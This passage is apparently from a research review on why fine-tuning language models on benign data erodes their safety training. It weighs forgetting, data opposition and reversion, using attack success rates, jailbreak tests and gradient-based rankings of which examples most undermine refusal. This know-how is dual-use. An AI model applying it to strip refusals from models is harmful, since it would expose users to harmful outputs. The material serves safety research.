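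When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Dolly, better training settings cut the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62%. The model's score on MT-Bench, which grades answers to general questions from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, the attack success rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67. If the model learned the Dolly data equally well in both runs, the drop in attack success rate on Dolly is evidence against the idea that the data itself opposes safety training.

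MT-Bench is a weak check on how much the models learned from Dolly. Qi and colleagues quote an official score of 6.27 for Llama-2-7B-Chat before fine-tuning. That score came from a different judge, so it isn't strictly comparable, but both Dolly models probably did worse on this test than the original. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had kept more of its old abilities rather than learned more from Dolly.

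The better settings also lowered scores on a set of complex but harmless prompts, from 80.5 to 74.8 for the Llama model, from 88.6 to 80.0 for Qwen2.5, and from 82.9 to 77.6 for Phi-3. Kim and colleagues treat this as a loss of usefulness. If the drop came from extra refusals, the models trained with gentler settings had kept more of their original caution in general, including some over-refusal. That would also happen if they had learned less of the habit of answering everything.

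Bad settings didn't always cause a loss of safety either. When Kim and colleagues trained on 50,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, the attack success rate was 0.19%, compared with 18.46% after training on a similar number of Alpaca examples.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) made a better-matched comparison in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, scoring the new task directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to select software tools and fill in the inputs, always for two epochs, and averaged the results over three runs. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but kept the score on a suite of older abilities 9.27 points higher. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B learned MMLU questions with essentially no loss of older abilities, and gained more on MMLU than with the aggressive settings that caused forgetting.

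Small batches preserved old abilities here, although they were usually associated with more harm in the sweep by Qi and colleagues. The two results are compatible. Smaller batches mean more steps, and at a fixed learning rate those steps stay the same size. If the learning rate is also reduced, the extra steps let the model finish learning the task through many small changes.

Joshi and colleagues also trained a model on chemistry questions and then on tool use. With aggressive settings in the second stage, the model scored 64% on tool use but lost much of its new chemistry ability. With gentler settings it kept both. Chemistry questions have nothing to do with refusal, and the model had learned them only shortly before, so sensitivity to the learning rate is evidently a general feature of recent learning and doesn't require a process aimed at safety.

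The suite of older abilities has nine categories, two of which test safety: refusal of harmful prompts and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Forgetting and targeted reversal could produce the same average across the suite. If the categories count equally, a difference of 9.27 points could come from a loss of about 9 points in every category, which would look like ordinary forgetting. It could also come from a loss of about 42 points in the two safety categories and none elsewhere, which would look like a process specific to safety.

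*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports learning-rate sweeps in which certain updates harmed older abilities without improving the new task, so fitting the new examples well can't explain those losses. The paper treats these runs as stress tests and doesn't offer them as the only explanation for what happens during useful learning. It also found that the learning rate changed which abilities suffered most, and that the pattern varied by model and task, so a control skill that survives at one rate might not survive at another.

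### Comparisons at similar distance

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) come closest to a comparison at equal distance from the starting model. They gave safety training to four Qwen2.5 models and one Mistral model, then fine-tuned all five on GSM8K. They used three learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $6\times10^{-5}$ and trained for one or two epochs, with and without LoRA. For each run, they plotted safety and helpfulness scores against the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning.

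Both scores fell as the divergence grew, and larger models lost less. At a divergence of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed in all five models. Ordinary forgetting predicts this joint decline, and so does reversion toward the base model, because helpfulness also comes largely from post-training. The idea that the fine-tuning data opposes safety training explains the decline less well. Correct math solutions may teach compliance, but there is no obvious reason they would make a model less helpful.

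Sabbaghi and colleagues divided each helpfulness score by its starting value but not the safety scores, so the curves don't show whether safety or helpfulness fell faster. KL divergence is also an awkward measure of distance here, because if the prompts include harmful requests, a model that stops refusing them has by definition moved further from the original model, whatever made it stop.

Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights moved further during fine-tuning tended to have higher attack success rates. But the runs also differed in their training settings, and probably in how much the models had learned, so the correlation doesn't show that the distance itself made attacks more successful.

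Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights and found that safety disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while general usefulness declined only slowly. Random noise has no tendency to undo safety training in particular, so safety can fail before other abilities without any targeted reversal.

But the noise was probably much larger than a typical fine-tuning update. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise of that size has a length of about $0.004\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx335$. Kim and colleagues plot the distances of their fine-tuned models on a scale that runs to about 6. If those distances are Euclidean, fine-tuning removed refusals with roughly a fiftieth of the movement. This agrees with the calculation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that random noise is a very inefficient way to remove refusal.

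Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples for five epochs, a total of five steps, after which the model gave harmful answers to 50% of their test instructions. At the same learning rate, about 390 steps on Alpaca had led to harmful answers to 34%. The direction in which training moves the weights therefore matters as well as the distance, at least when the data openly oppose refusal.

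### Longer training does not always do more harm

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, the share of harmful answers fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. They suggested that overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, had made the models worse at writing harmful answers too.

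The same team saw a different pattern with ten examples that taught models to adopt the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 7% of the time after three epochs, 49% after five and 87% after ten. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave them 54% of the time after three epochs, and its rate then stayed near 70%. These examples contained no harmful content, but they trained obedience directly, and we would expect a rise followed by a plateau if the data opposed the safety training. If Alpaca worked in the same way but more weakly, its effect should also have grown or leveled off, so its decline after one or three epochs needs another explanation.

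Studies disagree about whether training for more epochs makes a model more harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser and colleagues note that Qi and colleagues saw harmfulness decline with more epochs, while a 2024 study by Lyu and colleagues found that it generally increased. They add that researchers usually run such experiments once, with a single choice of settings, and have seldom explored the learning rate.

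The learning rate may account for part of the disagreement. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate stayed high through many epochs at $5\times10^{-5}$. At $2\times10^{-5}$, it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with longer training, while usefulness stayed about the same or improved. Kim and colleagues think the higher rate disrupts the model early in training, while the lower rate allows it to converge to a solution that is both safe and useful.

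### Grounding safety measurements in capability

A fine-tuned model's safety score depends on when the researcher stops training, and in many studies that point is arbitrary. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) propose choosing it the way a real user would. The researcher picks a task with checkable answers, selects the settings and stopping point that give the best accuracy, and measures the safety of the resulting model.

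They tested this with four small models on four tasks with checkable answers and on Alpaca. They used LoRA throughout, with four combinations of settings, and trained for five epochs. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. A study that stopped after one epoch could therefore report more damage than a user would get from the most accurate model. The table shows some of their results at the point of best accuracy. ARC consists of school science questions, BoolQ of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Science10k of science questions with worked reasoning.

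| Model | New task | Accuracy before and after | Harmful answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science10k | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BoolQ | 42.1% → 87.3% | 9.4% → 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | ARC | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |

In some cases accuracy rose a lot with little loss of safety, and in others safety improved too. The worst result, for Qwen3-4B on ARC, is also the least trustworthy. Fine-tuning on ARC teaches the model to answer with one letter, and the fine-tuned Qwen models often answered harmful requests the same way. The automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether the answers are coherent, for instance by measuring their perplexity under another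 language model.

The later recovery of safety could help identify the cause of its loss. Math and science problems contain no examples of refusal, so if refusals came back during training on them, the information behind refusal must have survived. That would suggest that fine-tuning had made this information inaccessible rather than erased it. It would also be hard to reconcile with the idea that the fine-tuning data works against refusal, because the models were still improving at the new task.

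But a fall in harmful answers doesn't necessarily mean that refusals have returned. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs according to one automatic judge, but compliance with requests rose according to another. The model was apparently refusing less but giving less harmful answers, much as the overfitting explanation would predict. The two judges' scores agreed more closely for larger models, where a real return of refusals is more plausible. Results also depended on the test questions. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

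Choosing the most accurate version of each model makes safety results more relevant to users, but it doesn't by itself match runs for a causal comparison, because their best accuracies can differ. Vishnubhotla and colleagues varied the LoRA settings and number of epochs, but not the learning rate. To test the explanations, a researcher would have to compare runs with several learning rates at the same accuracy.

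### A sweep that could separate the explanations

In such an experiment, a researcher would first give a model safety training and teach it a control skill, such as writing dates in an invented notation, using about as many examples for each. The researcher would then fine-tune copies of the model on a benign task with checkable answers, using learning rates that span perhaps a factor of 100, and save many versions along the way. They would score each version on the new task, refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal, the control skill and coherence, and measure how far its weights had moved. They would also need to repeat the run several times at each setting, because safety scores can vary with the random seed, as Fraser and colleagues found.

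Suppose refusal and the control skill both start at 95%. A low-rate run and a high-rate run both reach 70% accuracy on the new task, but the high-rate run has moved four times as far. With invented numbers, three of the explanations would predict results like these:

| Explanation | Refusal at the low and high rates | Control skill at the low and high rates |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 90% and 50% | 90% and 50% |
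| Opposition by the data | 60% and 60% | 94% and 94% |
| Reversion toward the base model | 60% and 60% | 60% and 60% |

In this comparison, behavior that the model can no longer access could look as if it had been erased, but some of it might return with further training. Refusal could also fall faster than the control skill under ordinary forgetting if it is unusually sensitive to disturbance. In that case, the difference between results at the two learning rates would be a better guide than the difference between refusal and the control skill.

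The researcher could then compare versions whose weights had moved equally far. If refusal was the same at every learning rate, the rate would affect refusal only by changing how far the weights move. If the high-rate runs still lost more refusal, either large individual steps do extra damage or the runs moved in different directions. Without the control skill, neither result would be strong evidence for or against reversal, because a higher rate might have damaged everything the model had learned recently.

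Joshi and colleagues come closest to this design. Their test suite includes two safety tests and a test of instruction following, which models also learn largely in post-training. Comparing these three scores between runs with equal gains on the new task would be a good first approximation, although models usually train on far more data for instruction following than for refusal.

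## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning data

If safety is unusually easy to lose, the order of training should matter. Ung and colleagues tested this by training the base Llama-2-7B model on a safety task and an ordinary task, in both orders. They trained for 100 steps per task, with about 2,200 examples for most tasks, and averaged three runs.

The three safety tasks were ToxiGenQA, in which the model judges whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic; BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias; and SaFeRDialogues, in which the model must reply gracefully after someone has objected to an offensive remark. The ordinary tasks were ARC, a set of school science questions, and two sets of commonsense questions, CommonsenseQA (five choices) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no). The table shows how many percentage points each task's score fell when the other task in the pair came second.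 A negative number means the score improved.

| Safety task | Ordinary task | Loss on the safety task | Loss on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | ARC | 43.45 | 1.02 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA | 46.85 | 16.87 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 13.52 | 7.37 |
| ToxiGenQA | ARC | 6.87 | 0.10 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.05 | 9.29 |
| SaFeRDialogues | ARC | 3.21 | 0.38 |
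| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 4.36 | −1.00 |

The safety task lost more than the ordinary task in all nine pairs, with an average loss of 17.9 points against 3.8. But losses varied within each type of task. They were small on the safety task SaFeRDialogues, while the ordinary task CommonsenseQA lost 16.87 points after training on BBQ.

Ung and colleagues think that curvature explains much of the difference. Across the six tasks, the sharpest curvature of the loss at the end of the first round of training accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. SaFeRDialogues had low curvature and lost little, which suggests that curvature mattered rather than whether the task concerned safety. That is what ordinary forgetting predicts, but six tasks are very few for a correlation.

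The model also forgot some parts of ToxiGenQA more than others. Its accuracy fell the most on statements about Muslims after each of the three ordinary tasks, and after CommonsenseQA 2.0 that drop was 10 points larger than the average across all groups. Science and commonsense questions have no obvious connection to Muslims in particular, so the weakness was probably in what the model had learned before those tasks.

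A higher learning rate on the second task increased forgetting of the first, as both explanations predict. The learning rate on the first task had no consistent effect.

In the table, the second task did the most damage when its answers had the same format as those of the first. BBQ, which has lettered answers, lost 43 and 47 points after the two ordinary tasks with lettered answers, but only 14 after the yes-or-no task. ToxiGenQA, which has two possible answers, lost 38 points after the yes-or-no task, but only 7 and 4 after the others. Curvature can't explain this pattern, because the curvature of the first task is the same whatever comes next. We would expect the pattern if the model had lost access to the first task.

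BBQ may be another case where the later fine-tuning data opposes what the model had learned. Half of BBQ's training questions give too little information to answer, and the right response is to say so. ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have a definite answer, so they may teach the model always to choose one. If half the test questions were also ambiguous, a model that got the clear questions right but always chose a person or group would score about 50% on BBQ. The model scored 55% after ARC and 51% after CommonsenseQA. Ung and colleagues also mention that their models generally did well on the clear questions and much worse on the ambiguous ones.

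The asymmetry doesn't favor targeted reversal, because none of these tasks tests refusal of harmful requests and the ordinary tasks are unfair controls. Ung and colleagues used a base model because refusals could have interfered with their measurements. The ordinary tasks draw on knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning on ARC may teach the model little beyond how to format its answers.

In a third round of training, a random 5% of the safety data (roughly 110 examples for BBQ or ToxiGenQA) nearly restored the lost performance, with only a small loss on the ordinary task. Five training steps with access to all the safety data worked about as well. This suggests that the model had not lost everything it learned, but the main comparison, with a base model trained on the same 5%, is missing.

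### Training a model on its own answers

If new material causes forgetting because it is new, a model should forget little when it trains on text it wrote itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues ran such a test by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to questions from Dolly and Alpaca. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on the same questions with the original answers. Each dataset had 14,624 examples. They trained for five epochs, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested the models on 440 harmful requests.

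The model ended up much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the original ones. With its own answers to the Dolly questions, it became safer after the first epoch but finished slightly less safe than it started. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety comes from the newness of the data, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning. However, after four epochs on the original Dolly answers, the model complied with 73% to 82% of the harmful requests, depending on the seed, so small differences between single runs mean little.

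The result fits both explanations because fine-tuning a model on its own answers produces much smaller updates. The model's prediction errors on those answers average out to zero, leaving only random variation, so the weights barely move. This limits both ordinary forgetting and reversion toward the base model, since each requires the weights to change. The data also does little to oppose the model's current behavior, because the model already gives these answers.

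The experiment does count against the simplest version of opposition, in which a model learns to comply just from seeing thousands of answered requests. The model's own answers presumably contained few refusals either, yet training on them did little harm. To do more harm, the answers apparently have to differ from what the model would have said. A useful third condition would use answers from another aligned model, which would be equally compliant but worded differently.

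The paper also leaves some doubt about which models it fine-tuned and whether they had much safety training to lose. It describes them as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to versions without "Instruct" in their names, which are normally the base models, and base models have had no safety training. If the paper used base models, fine-tuning them on Dolly could have made them more harmful simply by teaching them to answer requests, which fine-tuning on their own unpolished answers would not do. The experiment would then not show forgetting or reversal.

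Research on forgetting in general supports the idea that the size of the change matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. When the two methods led to similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier knowledge and abilities. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. Measuring the divergence on the new task avoids the problem in the study by Sabbaghi and colleagues, where a loss of refusals could itself increase the distance.

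The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference through the two directions of KL divergence. Let $P$ be the distribution of target answers and $Q$ the model's own distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\!\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right]$$

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the first quantity, which averages over the target answers. The model therefore has to make every answer in the dataset likely, including those it would almost never have produced. Reinforcement learning corresponds to the second quantity, which averages over the model's own answers, so it mainly adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already produces.

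Suppose a model solves math problems correctly in a brief style 90% of the time and in a detailed style 10% of the time, and the fine-tuning dataset has only detailed solutions. Supervised training pushes the model to use the detailed style every time. Once it does, its KL divergence from the original model is $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.3$, but it is no better at math. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't push the model toward either style.

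*Retaining by Doing* (2025) seems at first to contradict Fraser and colleagues, because it found that a model still forgot severely when trained on outputs its original version had generated. Forgetting was milder when the researchers generated fresh outputs at the start of every epoch, and when they used supervised training on outputs collected during reinforcement learning. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm protected old abilities about as well as a more elaborate one, which suggests that most of the protection came from the fresh data.

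The two findings may differ because of what the model was learning. Methods that teach a skill this way usually keep only the successful outputs, so the data differ from what the model would typically produce, whereas Fraser and colleagues were not teaching a new skill. A fixed set of outputs also becomes less typical of the model as the model changes, which might explain why training on its own Dolly answers helped safety at first and slightly harmed it later.

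### Benign and openly harmful data

Openly harmful data is designed to oppose refusal, and fine-tuning on it sharply reduces refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how likely five models were to begin an answer with a refusal. This probability ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across the models before harmful fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterward.

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained base versions of Llama-2 on 52,000 ordinary chats, either alone or with up to about 7,700 examples of safe answers to harmful prompts. The models trained only on ordinary chats are a control for comparing harmful and benign data, because they have no safety training to lose. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on four datasets: Alpaca; SAMSum, which contains 16,000 conversations with summaries; 100 Alpaca questions that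 mostly ask for lists; and 100 openly harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Model | Safety examples | Before | Alpaca | SAMSum | 100 list questions | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 79.0% | 75.3% |
| 7B | 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| 13B | None | 71.0% | 49.7% | 85.0% | 77.3% | 82.3% |
| 13B | 7,700 | 9.0% | 38.0% | 53.3% | 67.7% | 73.3% |

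Fine-tuning on Alpaca made the safety-trained models more harmful but the control models less harmful. If Alpaca's examples only taught compliance, both kinds of model should have become more harmful. It looks more like the safety-trained models lost what the safety examples had taught, through either forgetting or reversion. However, the scores count harmful answers, not refusals. The control models also scored lower for general usefulness after Alpaca, so they may have complied just as often but given worse answers.

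As expected, the 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers in all four models, but so did the 100 harmless list questions. In the safety-trained 7B model, the list questions raised that share about as much as the harmful examples did, and more than twice as much as the whole Alpaca dataset they came from. Unless the training settings were very different, the number of new examples does not reliably predict how much safety a model will lose.

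Fine-tuning didn't completely undo the safety training. After fine-tuning on any of the four datasets, the models trained on the full set of safety examples were still less harmful than the controls and the models trained on a random 1,000 safety examples. This is hard to reconcile with the rebound experiments by Ji and colleagues, in which models with more safety training ended up less safe, although those experiments used a different kind of opposing data.

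### What makes a benign example damaging

Hsiung and colleagues propose that fine-tuning does more harm when its data resemble the safety-training data. To measure the resemblance, they ran both datasets through a model without safety training and compared its internal activations at the end of each answer. For each fine-tuning task, they then trained separate aligned models on the safety examples most similar to that task, the least similar examples, and a random selection.

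Without any added defense, models built from the most similar examples ended up more harmful than those built from the least similar ones in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was one of the tests with openly harmful data. This consistency suggests a real effect, but most of the gaps were small. For the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuning on Alpaca led to 44.7% harmful answers with the similar examples and 39.7% with the dissimilar ones. Judging from the scores, there were about 300 test prompts, so the gap is about 15 answers. Models built from random examples sometimes did worse than both, although they should have fallen in between.

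The largest gap the paper highlights is 10.3 points, for the 13B model after fine-tuning on SAMSum. Some of this gap probably existed before fine-tuning, because the 13B models built from 5,000 similar examples already gave 16.7% harmful answers on average across the four tasks, compared with 10.3% for those built from dissimilar examples.

Similarity between examples doesn't clearly support either explanation. Catastrophic forgetting predicts more interference between examples that a model represents in similar ways. Targeted reversal predicts more damage to safety training when a fine-tuning request resembles a harmful prompt but the training answer complies. The similarity score combines the request's topic with the answer's format and wording, so it can't show which kind of resemblance matters.

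*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* instead examines each example's gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. The gradient's size roughly measures how much the example would change the model. The table shows how safety changed in the Dolly runs described earlier and in runs on randomly chosen examples.

| Model | Attack success rate before | Mid-sized gradients | Random | Largest gradients |
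|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

In a longer experiment that trained three models on four tasks in sequence, examples with small gradients did even less harm than those with mid-sized ones. The models trained on small-gradient examples also performed 0.8 to 1.9 points worse on the new tasks, so they may have kept more of their safety partly because they learned less.

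Many of the examples with large gradients asked the model to classify something or answer a question about a passage, and these examples were not especially provocative. Answers averaged 11.5 tokens in this group, 55 in the middle group and 202 in the group with the smallest gradients. The aligned model would normally have given a longer reply, so it assigned the short answers low probability. Short answers also tend to have larger gradients regardless of their content, because training usually averages the loss over all the tokens in an answer, and the gradients of many tokens partly cancel.

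This seems to favor novelty, because a one-word classification is no more compliant than a long, helpful reply and presumably gives the model less practice at complying. But the harm may look worse than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that an automatic judge often mistook single-letter answers for unsafe ones, and training on very short Dolly answers might produce a milder version of this problem.

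The paper's evidence for reversion has a similar weakness. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen2.5-7B was closer to its base model (a KL divergence of 0.14) than to the aligned one (0.25), unlike the Llama model described earlier. With mid-sized gradients, it was about equally far from the base model (0.18) and the aligned one (0.17). But people wrote Dolly's answers, often tersely, and a base model may produce such text more readily than a chatty assistant would. Learning Dolly's style could therefore bring a model closer to its base model without any separate tendency to revert.

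The researchers argue that the cause is the examples themselves and not just the size of their gradients. They tested this with gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each step. Clipping cut the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while training on examples with mid-sized gradients cut it to 10.2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the standard run already used a milder cap, and the optimizer rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so capping all of them may hardly shorten the steps. Clipping also doesn't stop the most surprising examples in a batch from dominating the direction of the update.

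### The size and direction of the update

An unfamiliar example can produce a large update that doesn't affect refusal, or a smaller one that damages it directly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* separates the size of an update from its direction better than the other studies do. It fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmful answers to find a "danger direction" in the weights, and gave another copy extra safety training to find a "safety direction". It then scored each benign example by how much the resulting update pointed in the danger direction rather than the safety direction.

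The score has a simple interpretation. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{harm}}$ the weights after training on harmful answers, and $\Delta\theta(z)$ the update from a single example $z$ at learning rate $\eta$. For small changes,

$$\Delta\theta(z)\cdot(\theta_{\text{harm}}-\theta_0)\approx\eta\left[L(z;\theta_0)-L(z;\theta_{\text{harm}})\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss on that example. The update points toward the harmful model if the harmful model would have found the answer easier to predict than the original model did. The answer itself need not be harmful.

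The researchers ranked the examples in each dataset, took five groups of 1,000 from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. They also tried a version of the score that didn't remove the effect of the update's size. These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-8B after training on groups from Dolly:

| Score | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
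| Direction only | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Direction and size | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |

Including gradient size made the ranking much less accurate, because it gave high scores to examples with short answers even when they did little damage. When examples were ranked by direction alone, the attack success rate fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 tests, which covered three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. This complicates the finding that large gradients predict damage, since they may be a useful warning sign in Dolly without being what makes its examples harmful.

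The rankings also predicted risk across models. When the researchers scored examples with a Llama model and trained Qwen3-8B on them, the attack success rate ranged from 42.6% for the riskiest group to 1.6% for the safest. Scores from Qwen3-8B also predicted risk for Llama-3.1-8B and larger Qwen models. The danger therefore depends on more than how unlikely an answer is under one particular model, though these models probably behave similarly and may assign low probability to similar answers.

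Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested a similar idea by removing risky examples from a much larger dataset. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3's 939,343 post-training examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They trained three small models on the rest and then attacked them with automatically optimized jailbreak prompts. Compared with training on the full dataset, removing these examples lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama, and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When they instead removed the 20% that a language model rated least safe based on their text, the rates were 47%, 39% and 46%.

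Gradients therefore distinguished examples whose differences were hard to see in their content. Reddy and colleagues found relatively many simple coding tasks, arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code among the examples they had removed. They suggest that direct answers might reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that they haven't established this. Brevity isn't the whole explanation, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 main parts of the dataset.

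They also summarize a 2024 study by He, Xia and Henderson, which found the same kind of concentration in a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples with gradients close to those of harmful data raised the attack success rate to more than 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Because the two sets were the same size, the difference came from which examples they contained.

These results also make it unlikely that fine-tuning causes reversion regardless of the data. After ten epochs on the safest 1,000 Dolly examples, Qwen3-8B answered fewer than 3% of harmful requests, even though the selection did not require examples that teach refusal. If fine-tuning had a strong general tendency to return models to their base behavior, Qwen3-8B should have answered more of these requests.

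It is less clear whether benign data literally undoes safety training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction during benign fine-tuning but hardly at all along the safety direction. If fine-tuning had reversed safety training, we might expect the weights to move clearly backward along the safety direction. But the researchers found that direction by giving extra safety training to models that were already aligned, so it may differ from the change the original developers made.

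When the fine-tuning data are openly harmful, opposition to refusal predicts damage to safety training better than novelty does, because a hundred such examples can do more damage than tens of thousands of ordinary ones. When the data are benign, novelty seems to be necessary for damage, since a model has little to learn from answers it would have given anyway, but novelty doesn't identify the most damaging examples very well. Opposition identifies them much better if it is measured by how closely an example's update resembles the update from harmful answers.

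That resemblance is weaker evidence for opposition than it may seem. The safest groups of Dolly examples also consist of requests with answers, so compliance alone can't make an example dangerous. The danger direction includes the typical length, tone and format of harmful training sets as well as the willingness to answer. Researchers could separate these by finding the direction from pairs of harmful answers and refusals that match in length and style, then checking whether it still picks out the same benign examples.

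## What happens to other skills learned after pretraining

The most direct way to distinguish ordinary forgetting from the effect of training data that opposes refusal is to measure refusal alongside another skill learned in post-training, as a control. Forgetting should weaken both, while opposing data should weaken only refusal. Reversion toward the base model would also weaken both, so this test can't distinguish it from forgetting. The task-order experiments by Ung and colleagues lacked such a control.

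### Refusal and conversation after benign fine-tuning

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports unusually full side-by-side measurements of safety and conversation quality. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on seven benign datasets. They counted an answer to a harmful request as safe if it contained typical refusal phrases, and repeated the test with jailbreak text added to each request. They measured conversation quality by the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which is the share of 805 instructions for which GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

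| Fine-tuning data | Safe answers | Safe answers with jailbreak text | Conversation win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| OpenFunctions (calls to software tools) | 98.3% | 87.3% | 35.5% |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 82.1% | 54.8% | 23.4% |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 96.7% | 83.7% | 76.5% |
| Alpaca | 86.5% | 52.7% | 27.6% |
| Dolly | 81.7% | 26.5% | 22.1% |
| LIMA (general instructions) | 81.4% | 58.1% | 41.3% |
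| OpenHermes (general instructions) | 91.5% | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Fine-tuning clearly weakened other skills besides refusal. In five of the seven runs, the win rate fell by more than 20 points, and in each of those it fell further than the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests. Scores on general knowledge barely changed. Tool use could decline even more than conversation. After training on MagiCoder, the model's score on OpenFunctions fell from 19.6 to 3.6, though the model still gave safe answers to nearly all plain harmful requests.

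But some datasets caused one loss with little or none of the other. Fine-tuning on OpenFunctions nearly halved the win rate but hardly changed refusal, while OpenHermes cut the share of safe answers under jailbreaks by 27 points without lowering the win rate. The content of the datasets probably explains much of this. OpenHermes consists mainly of GPT-4 answers, filtered to remove refusals, so it trains a model to converse well but not to refuse. OpenFunctions trains a model to write terse function calls, which are judged worse as chat answers. The outcome also depends on the model, since the same OpenFunctions data raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 75.3% to 79.8% and cut its safe answers under jailbreaks from 94.8% to 79.8%.

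A model's conversational skill can collapse after training on an unrelated task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a 41.6% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Supervised fine-tuning on instruction-following prompts cut this to 23.5%, training on MMLU questions cut it to 11.6%, and training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, cut it to zero. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks left it between 41% and 43%. Learning to solve arithmetic puzzles doesn't require a model to converse worse, so this looks like ordinary forgetting. It is quite possibly a loss of access to the skill, since the model may have answered every prompt in the puzzle's format. *Retaining by Doing* averages its two safety tests with other skills, so refusal can't be compared directly.

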